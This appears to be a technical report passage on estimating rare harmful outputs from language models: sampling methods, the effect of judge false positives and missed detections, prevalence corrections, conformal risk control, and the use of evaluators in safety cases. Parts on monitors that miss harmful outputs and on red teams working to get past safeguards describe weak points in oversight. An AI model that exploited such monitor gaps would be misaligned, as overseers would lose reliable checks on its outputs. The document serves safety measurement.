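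Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because plain sampling used only 10,000 outputs per request. If the judge flags exactly one of those, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful outputs. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check.

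As in labelling, harms that the method rarely samples can distort the estimate. Suppose the original gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the variant makes only the first kind more common. About 95% of the time, a sample of 1,000 outputs will contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. When one appears, it has a weight of 1 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually runs the test once.

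Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and designed a method to limit it. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could verify independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In one group of events, defined by whether particular tokens (words or parts of words) were present, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events. When each estimate used 128 outputs from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability. These tests are stronger evidence that the statistics work than a comparison with 10,000 outputs. But a program can identify such events without error, so the tests don't show how the method would perform with a judge of harm that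 makes mistakes.

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant, but they measure how often models intermediate between it and the original comply with harmful requests, then extrapolate the trend to the original. They tested on Qwen 3 4B whether their method could distinguish requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, a method could separate the two groups well and still give inaccurate probabilities.

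An accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model, and some of the estimated probabilities of a harmful output changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were good. That test was probably easier than a real forecast, because the random split put versions of the same request in both groups.

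### Working towards severe outputs in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs neither a variant nor access to the model's internal workings. RareTrap draws 1,000 prompts at random, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and makes small random changes to those prompts. It accepts a change only if the new response is at least as severe as the cutoff for that 10%, then raises the cutoff and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed each cutoff. In one test, severity was response length and the target was 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. A tenth of responses passed each of the first three and 33.5% passed the last, so the estimate from 3,700 responses was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about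 1 in 3,000.

In four comparisons, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and generating them differently changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so these figures are not deployment rates. Eshra and colleagues measured only excessive length and repetition, which a program can count exactly. They note that tied scores can bias the result. Ties would be a serious problem with a judge that rates harm from 1 to 5, because nearly all responses would get a 1 and the method couldn't identify those closest to being harmful.

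*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished outputs. The method generates text only from the original model and periodically shifts computation towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

### How the evaluator's errors change the estimate

If a model produces harm at a true rate p, the rate an evaluator reports will on average be

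measured rate = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate p is 1 in 10,000, recall is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 0.00106 (0.00006 from true positives and 0.0010 from false positives), more than ten times the true rate. With no false positives, the measured rate would be 40% too low. The table shows the measured rate as a multiple of the true rate, with recall fixed at 0.6.

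| True rate | No false positives | False-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | False-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 101 | 1,001 |

An evaluator with a recall of 0.6 misses 40% of harmful outputs, which lowers the estimated rate of harm by 40% however rare the harm is. False positives matter more as harm gets rarer, because they keep the measured rate from falling much below the false-positive rate.

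Published false-positive rates are far above 1 in 1,000. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared evaluators on 1,040 responses, 48 of which people had labelled as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 and flagged 6 of the other 992, for a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and flagged 20, for a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If those error rates also applied where harm occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the HarmBench classifier would flag outputs at about 60 times the true rate of harm, and Llama Guard 3, despite its better recall, at about 200 times.

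*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators, and even the best had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on two sets of human-labelled responses. These sets contain many borderline responses to jailbreaks, and the second leaves out refusals. A safe model's outputs would mostly be plain refusals, which are easier to recognise as harmless, so the false-positive rate could be much lower. A developer would have to measure it on such outputs.

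False positives matter even more when each query is sampled many times. If a model never responds harmfully to a query, the chance that the evaluator flags at least one of N outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false-positive rate and errors are independent. With 10,000 outputs per query and a false-positive rate of only 1 in 10,000, about 63% of such queries would look as if they could produce harm. Keeping that figure below 5% requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200,000.

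This matters for the results of Angell and colleagues, who counted a request if the judge flagged even one of its 10,000 outputs. Their judge was a small model trained for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more out of 1 as harmful. The paper reports no comparison with human labels on the outputs it studied, either for this judge or for GPT-OSS-120B, which judged sycophancy and hallucination. The close match between importance sampling and plain sampling can't reveal the judge's mistakes because both methods used the same judge.

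*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's scores with the median ratings of five human labellers on 1,361 responses. The scores differed from the median by 0.084 on average, but by 0.244 on responses that people considered at least slightly harmful. That is about one step on the judge's scale, enough to move a response across the 0.75 threshold. The judge's correlation of 0.90 is for its ranking of whole jailbreak methods, not of single responses.

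None of these figures gives the false-positive rate at 0.75, and the dataset is too small to show that it is very low. Even if all 1,361 responses had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1 in 450. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless responses with no false positives.

The judge flagged at least one output for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which provides some reassurance that false positives are rare. If they were equally likely for every request, their rate on that model's outputs could not have been above about 1 in 50,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, a rate of 1 in 7,400 would be enough to produce the whole 74%. The judge might make more mistakes on one model's refusals than on another's, so the low rate for Olmo may not hold for Llama. Pernice and Aranguri's labels are also vulnerable to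 false positives. They drew 100,000 outputs per request, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would wrongly mark 63% of the requests that the model always refused.

False positives can also make an extrapolated forecast too low, even though they make the test queries look more dangerous than they are. In the earlier example, the true elicitation probabilities were 1 in a million for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would raise the measured values to about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. Risk would seem to grow much more slowly with the number of queries, and the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.07%, which is about 25 times too low.

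In a stepwise search, the evaluator's errors also affect which outputs the search explores. If the evaluator gives a severe kind of output a low score, the search discards that kind at an early cutoff. If it scores a harmless kind too high, later steps concentrate on that kind.

A developer can remove false positives by having people read the flagged outputs, which are few when harm is rare. If there are too many to read, reading a sample gives the evaluator's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends using precision to calculate the chance that at least one flagged output is really harmful. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, that chance is 22% for a query with one flag and 92% with ten. After a similar correction in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), success rates fell considerably in some settings, but repeated attempts remained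 much more effective than single ones. Neither method recovers harmful outputs that the evaluator missed. A developer who knows both error rates can instead solve the formula for p, but the answer is unreliable when p is far below the false-positive rate.

### Estimating the shape of the tail

Some researchers try to estimate how quickly severe outputs become rarer, as well as how many there are. They take the scores above a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the share of those scores that exceed the threshold by more than y is

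(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is 0, the share falls exponentially, as in the Gumbel family. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and very extreme scores are more common. If it is negative, there is a maximum score. Small differences in ξ matter a great deal for extrapolation. At y = 10σ, the share is 0.005% if ξ is 0 and 0.85% if ξ is 0.28.

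Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that such a difference can nearly disappear in a larger sample. Zhou scored the toxicity of a small Qwen model's outputs with and without noise in its input. With 2,000 prompts per condition, ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard test of whether the distribution fitted the data did not detect a problem in the smaller study.

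The large values of ξ were also an artifact of the score scale. The toxicity classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. When only the top 1% of scores were used, one of these models instead had a ξ of −1.01, which implies a hard upper limit. The limit arose because the classifier gave many different toxic outputs nearly the same score, just below 1. When Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, all four models had tails that were close to exponential or slightly lighter. AI judges that rate harm from 1 to 10 also have a maximum score, so a tail index calculated from their ratings needs the same caution.

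Zhou gives a minimum sample size for comparing two tail indices. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, each condition needs at least

15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold. If ξ is near 0 and the threshold selects the top 5% of scores, the requirements are:

| Difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
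| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

The smaller study had 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, but it would have needed about 670 to detect a difference of 0.28 between tail indices as large as those it reported. The figures in the table are minimums. Zhou's rule requires non-overlapping confidence intervals and a difference above 0.10. With 1,570 scores, it reached an 80% success rate only when the true difference was about 0.15.

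The rule is part of a protocol that Zhou fixed before the main study. Two models must have nearly the same average score, both overall and among their worst 10% of outputs. Enough scores must lie above the threshold, the distribution must fit, and ξ must stay about the same at nearby thresholds. The last condition excluded a difference of 0.139 between two models because it appeared at only one of five thresholds. None of the six pairs of models passed every check, but only one pair was similar enough on both averages for a fair comparison. The study therefore shows that false differences are easy to produce, but it doesn't rule out real ones.

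Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is 0 for their scores instead of estimating it. This makes their forecasts more stable, but ten queries are too few to check the assumption, because an estimate of ξ from ten values would have a standard error of about 0.3. A developer can test the forecast directly by predicting the score of the riskiest of 100,000 queries from a random 1,000 of them, and checking that prediction before extrapolating to 100 million.

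## Correcting for an evaluator that misses the tail

A team that knows an evaluator's error rates can correct the reported rate of harm or change the system so that fewer harmful outputs get through. Correcting the rate doesn't make anyone safer. If an evaluator with 40% recall correctly flags 20 tail items, the team can estimate that there were about 50, but the other 30 or so still reached users, and nobody knows which outputs they were.

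### Correcting with precision and recall

Precision multiplied by the number of flagged outputs gives the number of tail items the evaluator caught. So does recall multiplied by the number of tail items. Setting the two equal gives

true rate = flag rate × precision / recall.

Some researchers apply only half of this formula. Gao, for example, recommends that papers on jailbreaks multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but, as Gao acknowledges, doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. The table applies both corrections to Gao's four evaluators, which all judged the same 596 responses.

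| Evaluator | Flag rate | Flag rate × precision | Precision / recall | Fully corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% | 0.835 / 0.974 = 0.86 | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% | 0.810 / 0.648 = 1.25 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 0.940 / 0.174 = 5.4 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.889 / 0.059 = 15 | 45% |

Multiplying by precision works well for the classifier, but it moves the other three rates further from their true values. The full correction lowers the classifier's rate by 14%, raises Phi-3.5-mini's by 25% and raises Qwen2.5-7B's more than fivefold.

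All four corrected rates equal 45% only because precision and recall were measured on the same responses as the flag rates. The correction would be much less certain on new responses, especially for the weakest evaluators. Qwen2.5-3B caught 16 of about 270 harmful responses, so the 95% interval for its recall is about 3.4% to 9.4%, and the right correction factor could be anywhere from 9 to 26.

The team also has to measure precision on the same population whose rate of harmful outputs it wants to estimate. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If it kept the same error rates on traffic where 1% of outputs were harmful, it would flag 16.8% of them, and multiplying by 0.86 would give a rate of 14%. This estimate is far above the true 1% because the classifier's precision on that traffic would be about 6%, not 83.5%.

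### Correcting with recall and the false-positive rate

Rogan and Gladen introduced a correction for medical screening that doesn't use precision. Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease. The correction solves the earlier formula for the measured rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

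In the example above, this gives (0.168 − 0.160) / (0.974 − 0.160), or the correct 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the formula in simulations where the true rate was 50% but the rate in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. The formula's estimates remained unbiased, unlike those from corrections that assume the same rate in both sets.

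The weakness of the formula is its uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance, which in this report's terms is

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p²R(1 − R)/a + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/b] / (R − F)².

Here *q* is the flag rate among *n* scored outputs, and *p* is the corrected rate. *R* is the recall, measured on *a* tail items, and *F* is the false-positive rate, measured on *b* harmless items. When harm is rare, the term with *F* is usually much larger than the others.

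Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the evaluator scores a million outputs. The team has measured a recall of 60% on 100 harmful outputs and a false-positive rate of 1% on 2,000 harmless ones. The evaluator flags 1.06% of outputs, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But the standard error is 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the estimate. If the team had seen 16 false positives instead of 20, the estimate would have been 0.44%, and with 24 it would have been −0.24%. Scoring more outputs wouldn't help, and reducing the standard error to half the true rate would take about 130,000 labelled harmless outputs.

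The team would do much better to use the 2,000 labels on outputs that the evaluator flagged. Reviewers would confirm about 113 of them as harmful, a precision of 5.7%. Multiplying the flag rate by this precision and dividing by recall again gives 0.1%, but with a standard error of only about 0.012 percentage points. For rare harm, correcting with precision and recall is usually better, as long as the precision comes from current traffic. If the team also has a weighted sample of the unflagged outputs, it can estimate the prevalence directly and needs neither formula.

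A few labels can decide a corrected estimate. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. With no false positives, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been about −1%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the equivalent of the false-positive rate for one catalogue of films came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

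Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, which in a safety report could look like evidence that no harm occurred. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the flag rate is below the measured false-positive rate of 3.2%. That figure comes from 3 errors in 94 cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as low as 0.7%. A flag rate of 3.2%, which the formula corrects to zero, could therefore mean a true rate of about 3%.

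If the evaluator flags nothing, the formula can't estimate the true rate, because zero multiplied by any correction factor is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

Using the labels to correct an evaluator can be worse than ignoring the evaluator and labelling a random sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the conditions under which correction gives the lower variance. With 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, their formula favours correction only when harm occurs in more than about 1% of outputs. The formula assumes that the labelled items are a random sample. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the conditions for correction to reduce variance, although one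 did on an easier benchmark.

### When the error rates change

Both corrections assume that the evaluator's recall on the new outputs is the same as on the labelled ones. But recall can easily change. In Gao's experiments, putting a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response made Phi-3.5-mini miss 39% of the responses it had previously caught. If a new model often began its harmful answers this way, the judge's recall on them would fall from 65% to about 40%, and the old correction would give a rate about 39% too low.

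Changes in the evaluator's error rates are particularly dangerous when a developer compares two models. Suppose 2% of the old model's outputs are harmful, and the evaluator has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The new model produces harm in 3% of outputs, but the harm is subtler, so recall drops to 40% while the false-positive rate stays the same. The flag rate falls from 2.6% to 2.2%. If the developer corrects both flag rates using the old error rates, the estimated rate of harm falls by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, even though the true rate has risen by half.

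Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. For the other judge, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.53. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct both models' scores produced a confident comparison that favored the wrong model. The correction formula divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies every other error.

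Fiedler had better results with prediction-powered inference. This method averages the human labels, then adjusts that average based on the difference between the evaluator's flag rates on the labelled items and on all outputs. If the evaluator is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight. But it needs human labels for each model, and when harm is rare, those labels would include very few tail items.

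### Conformal tail risk control

Conformal tail risk control, the method Chen and colleagues developed, limits the harm that reaches users instead of correcting an estimate. It chooses an evaluator cutoff that keeps conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average severity of the worst outputs, below a target. The severity scores come from human raters. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and generate several candidate responses to each.
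2. Have both the evaluator and the raters score every candidate.
3. For each possible cutoff, keep the candidates that the evaluator scores below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no candidates remain, record zero, because the system would decline to answer.
4. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across all the prompts, then add a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
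5. Start with the strictest cutoff and loosen it until the bound exceeds the target. Use the loosest cutoff before that point.

Because step 3 records the worst rating, the system can send any of the remaining candidates without exceeding the limit. For the same reason, loosening the cutoff can never lower the recorded risk, so the search in step 5 can stop at the first failure.

The standard error of the average rating for the worst share s of n prompts is a standard deviation divided by s√n. The standard deviation is calculated over all n ratings, after raising every rating below the start of the tail to the value where the tail starts. Suppose a team samples 1,000 prompts, rates harm from 0 to 1 and wants the worst tenth to average at most 0.25. At a cutoff of 0.4, the worst 100 ratings average 0.22 with a standard error of 0.014, so the upper bound is 0.243 and the cutoff passes. At a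 cutoff of 0.5, they average 0.24 with a standard error of 0.015. This cutoff fails because the upper bound is 0.265, even though the average is below the target.

In their toxicity tests, Chen and colleagues generated 40 responses to each of the 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32, removing poor and repetitive ones. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to test it, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and 95% confidence. Two other ways of calculating the bound also met the targets but were stricter, so the system had to generate more responses before one passed.

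The guarantee would hold even if the evaluator scored responses at random, but the cutoff would be so strict that the system would rarely answer or would have to generate many responses first. On average, the system generates five responses to a prompt if a fifth of them pass the cutoff, and 100 if one in 100 passes.

However, a limit on CVaR can allow a lot of serious harm. A target of 0.25 for the worst tenth could be met even if a quarter of that tenth, or 2.5% of all responses, got the worst possible rating. To limit such responses to 1 in 10,000, a team could set a target of 0.1 for the worst 0.1%. But in a sample of 6,000 prompts, only six responses would be in that group, and the main guarantee holds only for large samples. One of the stricter bounds is valid for any sample size, but it would take more than 18,000 prompts to establish anything about the worst 1%.

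The guarantee also fails if users start sending different kinds of prompts. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this by adjusting the cutoff after every response. In tests with a target of 0.1 for the worst 15%, CVaR stayed close to the target even as the researchers made toxic responses more common. A fixed cutoff chosen from the first 1,000 examples was also safe, but far stricter than necessary. The adjustable version needs a new rating after every round, which would be expensive with human raters. By the paper's formulas, its worst-case guarantee also allows CVaR to exceed the target by more than 0.1 until roughly 25,000 rounds have passed, though in the tests CVaR settled much sooner.

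Neither version protects against harm that the raters miss, because the method treats any response they rate low as safe.

### The cost of catching more

A team that monitors outputs can always catch more of the tail by lowering the evaluator's threshold, but finding each additional tail item requires reviewing more outputs. The table uses the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 and a tail of the worst 1%, or 10,000 items in a million outputs.

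| Flag rate | Tail recall | Extra reviews per additional tail item |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8 |
| 5% | 36% | 17 |
| 10% | 52% | 31 |
| 20% | 71% | 53 |
| 42% | 90% | 117 |

Reaching 90% recall would require reviewing 420,000 outputs. Lowering the threshold helps most when the missed outputs scored just below it. It does little to catch harmful outputs that the evaluator rated safe with high confidence.

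Adding a second evaluator and averaging the scores can raise recall without giving reviewers more to read. How much it helps depends on whether the two evaluators make the same mistakes. If each of k evaluators has a correlation r with human scores and a correlation c with each of the others, their average has a correlation with human scores of

r / √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

The next table uses this formula with r = 0.5 and the same tail.

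| Set-up | Flag rate | Tail recall |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 5% | 36% |
| One evaluator with a lower threshold | 10% | 52% |
| Average of two evaluators with unrelated errors | 5% | 52% |
| Average of two evaluators whose scores correlate at 0.8 | 5% | 39% |
| Average of any number whose scores correlate at 0.8 | 5% | At most 43% |

Averaging across evaluators removes only the mistakes that differ between them. If their errors are unrelated, adding a second evaluator helps as much as doubling the number of reviews, but if they share errors, even an unlimited number of evaluators would miss more than half of the tail.

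Choosing models from different companies helps, as Apollo Research found, but the models may still make related errors. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a panel of six models from different families with a panel of 12 people on 150 items. Across all the items, each panel's average was highly reliable, but the two averages agreed less well. Adding more models of the same kinds therefore probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

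The study mainly examined the grading scale. People and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5, less on 0 to 100, and least on 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the difference came from the range of numbers rather than how many scores were available. The best scale varied between tasks, and 25 items per task are too few to show which scale is best for rare harm.

A finer scale can still help a team control its flag rate. Suppose an evaluator gives 4% of outputs a score of 4 or 5 and another 15% a score of 3. A team that can review 5% of outputs must then flag either 4% or 19%. Finer scores would let it choose a threshold in between, but only if the evaluator used them, and Landesberg's judge left most of its scale unused.

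Sending uncertain cases to people works when the evaluator tends to be less confident about the cases it gets wrong, but it can be expensive. For the commercial judge Jev, the stricter confidence threshold that removed most of the confident misses would add 436,000 reviews per million outputs if people did the second checks.

Sending people only the cases on which two evaluators disagree usually costs less. If each evaluator flags 1% of outputs and half of each one's flags overlap, they disagree on 1% of outputs. This catches harm that only one evaluator flags, but not harm that both pass. For example, comparing Jev's confident verdicts with Llama Guard 3's would have left half of Jev's confident misses undetected.

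Sometimes a judge's instructions leave out certain kinds of problem, and every judge that follows them will have the same gap. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' ordering system could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found, including errors in the customer's basket and missed allergies, fitted none of these categories. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's written notes described 114 problems with baskets or order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule.

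Adding the missing categories and connecting the judge to the gate would take little computing, but it could greatly increase the number of reviews. The judge had noted a suspected problem in 125 of the 220 conversations, so flagging every conversation with a note would have sent 57% of them to reviewers. The team would also need to have the judge rate how serious each problem was, then check those ratings against human ones.

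## Reporting tail recall in a safety case

After estimating an evaluator's recall, a developer still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release or keep running. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies set out the reasoning for such decisions in a safety case. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

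### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the developer has to show, the argument is a set of claims that together imply the system meets that level, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope gives the conditions under which they hold. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

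In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) describe the argument in more detail. Their template for cyberattack risks uses two main kinds of step. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test, and it needs a side-claim that the substitute is representative. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

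When developers use an evaluator in a safety case, they usually conclude that few outputs were harmful because few were flagged, without writing this step down. The table sets out the step for the stratified sampling example, assuming the developer wants to show that at most 0.5% of outputs are seriously harmful.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.5% of outputs are seriously harmful |
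| Evidence | The evaluator flagged 500 of 100,000 outputs, and about 300 of those are seriously harmful (0.3%) |
| Argument | Substitution: harmful outputs that the evaluator flagged stand in for all harmful outputs |
| Side-claim | The evaluator misses few seriously harmful outputs |
| Scope | One version of the model, one week of traffic and one evaluator threshold |
| Defeater | People found 2 seriously harmful outputs among 2,000 that the evaluator had not flagged |

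If the developer considers only the evidence, the claim looks secure, because 0.3% is well below 0.5%. Adding the estimated 100 misses raises the rate to 0.4%, and the claim still holds. At the upper limit of 359 misses, the rate is about 0.7% and the claim fails. A developer who never writes down the side-claim has no reason to do this calculation.

Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in the template itself. One of its claims, that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

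### Evaluator errors in published safety cases

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types. An evaluator can have a different role in each.

| Argument | What the developer argues | What an evaluator's miss would do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Record a successful dangerous task as a failure |
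| Control | The system can't cause one under existing safeguards | Let a harmful output through the monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Leave rare bad behaviour out of the test results |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Approve an unsafe system |

Grading errors matter least for some inability arguments. The template for cyberattack risks, for example, uses security exercises in which the model has to find a random string hidden in a target system, and a program can check the string exactly. No comparable check exists for dangerous medical advice or manipulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes inability cases for models that lack dangerous capabilities and cases based on safeguards for models that have them. As models improve and gain such capabilities, developers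 will depend more on monitoring.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of a safety case based on safeguards. In it, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how long each person took to get a given number of answers. A mathematical model then converts those times into an estimate of how much harm novices could do with the assistant.

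The case depends on this evaluation being conservative, meaning that it must not make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The four sub-claims that support this cover the choice of requests, the safeguards tested, the red team's skill and incentives, and whether the model behaves as it would in deployment, but none covers grading errors.

Such errors could make the evaluation less conservative. Suppose a red-teamer obtains one useful answer every 10 hours, but the grader recognises only 60% of them, so the records show one every 16.7 hours. If an attack needs 30 answers, the developer will estimate that getting past the safeguards takes 500 hours instead of 300, and will underestimate the risk. Letting red-teamers appeal against the grader's verdicts would help, because they are paid for success and so have a reason to report misses. But a red-teamer without specialist knowledge may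 not know that an answer would have worked.

The safeguards in this example also include an output classifier that blocks harmful responses. The red team tests that classifier directly, since any useful answer the classifier fails to block counts as a success for the red team. This test works only if the developer grades the answers in some other way. If the same classifier both blocked and graded responses at the same threshold, it would grade every response it let through as harmless, and the measured success rate would be zero however many harmful answers the red team obtained.

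A weak side-claim can also lower confidence in the whole case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of the cyberattack template with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the developer were 99.3% confident in six parts but only 90% confident that the evaluator misses little, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 86%. This calculation treats the parts as independent, and supporting the same claim with several different arguments could give higher confidence.

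Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer can make a weaker claim and hold it with more confidence. In the running example, the evidence supports "at most 1% of outputs are seriously harmful", which is a weaker claim than "at most 0.5%".

### What to report

A reader needs ten items to judge an evaluator's part in a safety case. The table fills them in for the running example, with invented details where the example had none.

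| Item | Example entry | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail definition | At least two of three experts rate the output 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity | An evaluator can do well under one definition and badly under another |
| Population and dates | 100,000 outputs from version 3 of the assistant, 1–7 October 2026 | Recall may differ for other models, users or months |
| Labellers and their agreement | Three experts per output, who didn't see the scores; a second panel put 80% of the first panel's tail items in the tail | Agreement shows how much recall even a good evaluator could reach |
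| Numbers labelled | 200 of 500 flagged outputs (120 in the tail) and 2,000 of 99,500 unflagged outputs (2 in the tail) | Readers can recalculate the other figures |
| Tail recall and its lower limit | 75%, with a lower limit of 46% | The estimate alone hides how few misses it depends on |
| False-positive rate | 0.2%, at a flag rate of 0.5% | Flagging everything would give 100% recall |
| Results by type of harm | See the next table | A good average can hide a type the evaluator rarely catches |
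| Evaluator version and threshold | Model name, prompt version 12, flags scores of 7 or more | Recall may change with any of these |
| Known shifts | Voice input added on 20 October; not tested | Readers can see which traffic the result doesn't cover |
| The claim at the lower limit | At most 0.7% of outputs are seriously harmful | Decision-makers see what the evidence supports if the evaluator is as weak as the data allow |

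The report should also say how the developer calculated the limit. The 46% is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, whereas a one-sided 95% limit would be 49%.

Results by type are usually much less certain than the overall result. Suppose the tail items in the example were of three types:

| Type of harm | Tail items among 200 flagged outputs | Tail items among 2,000 unflagged outputs | Estimated recall | 95% range |
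|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 70 | 1 | 78% | 39–99% |
| Fraud | 45 | 0 | 100% | 38–100% |
| Chemical weapons | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4–91% |

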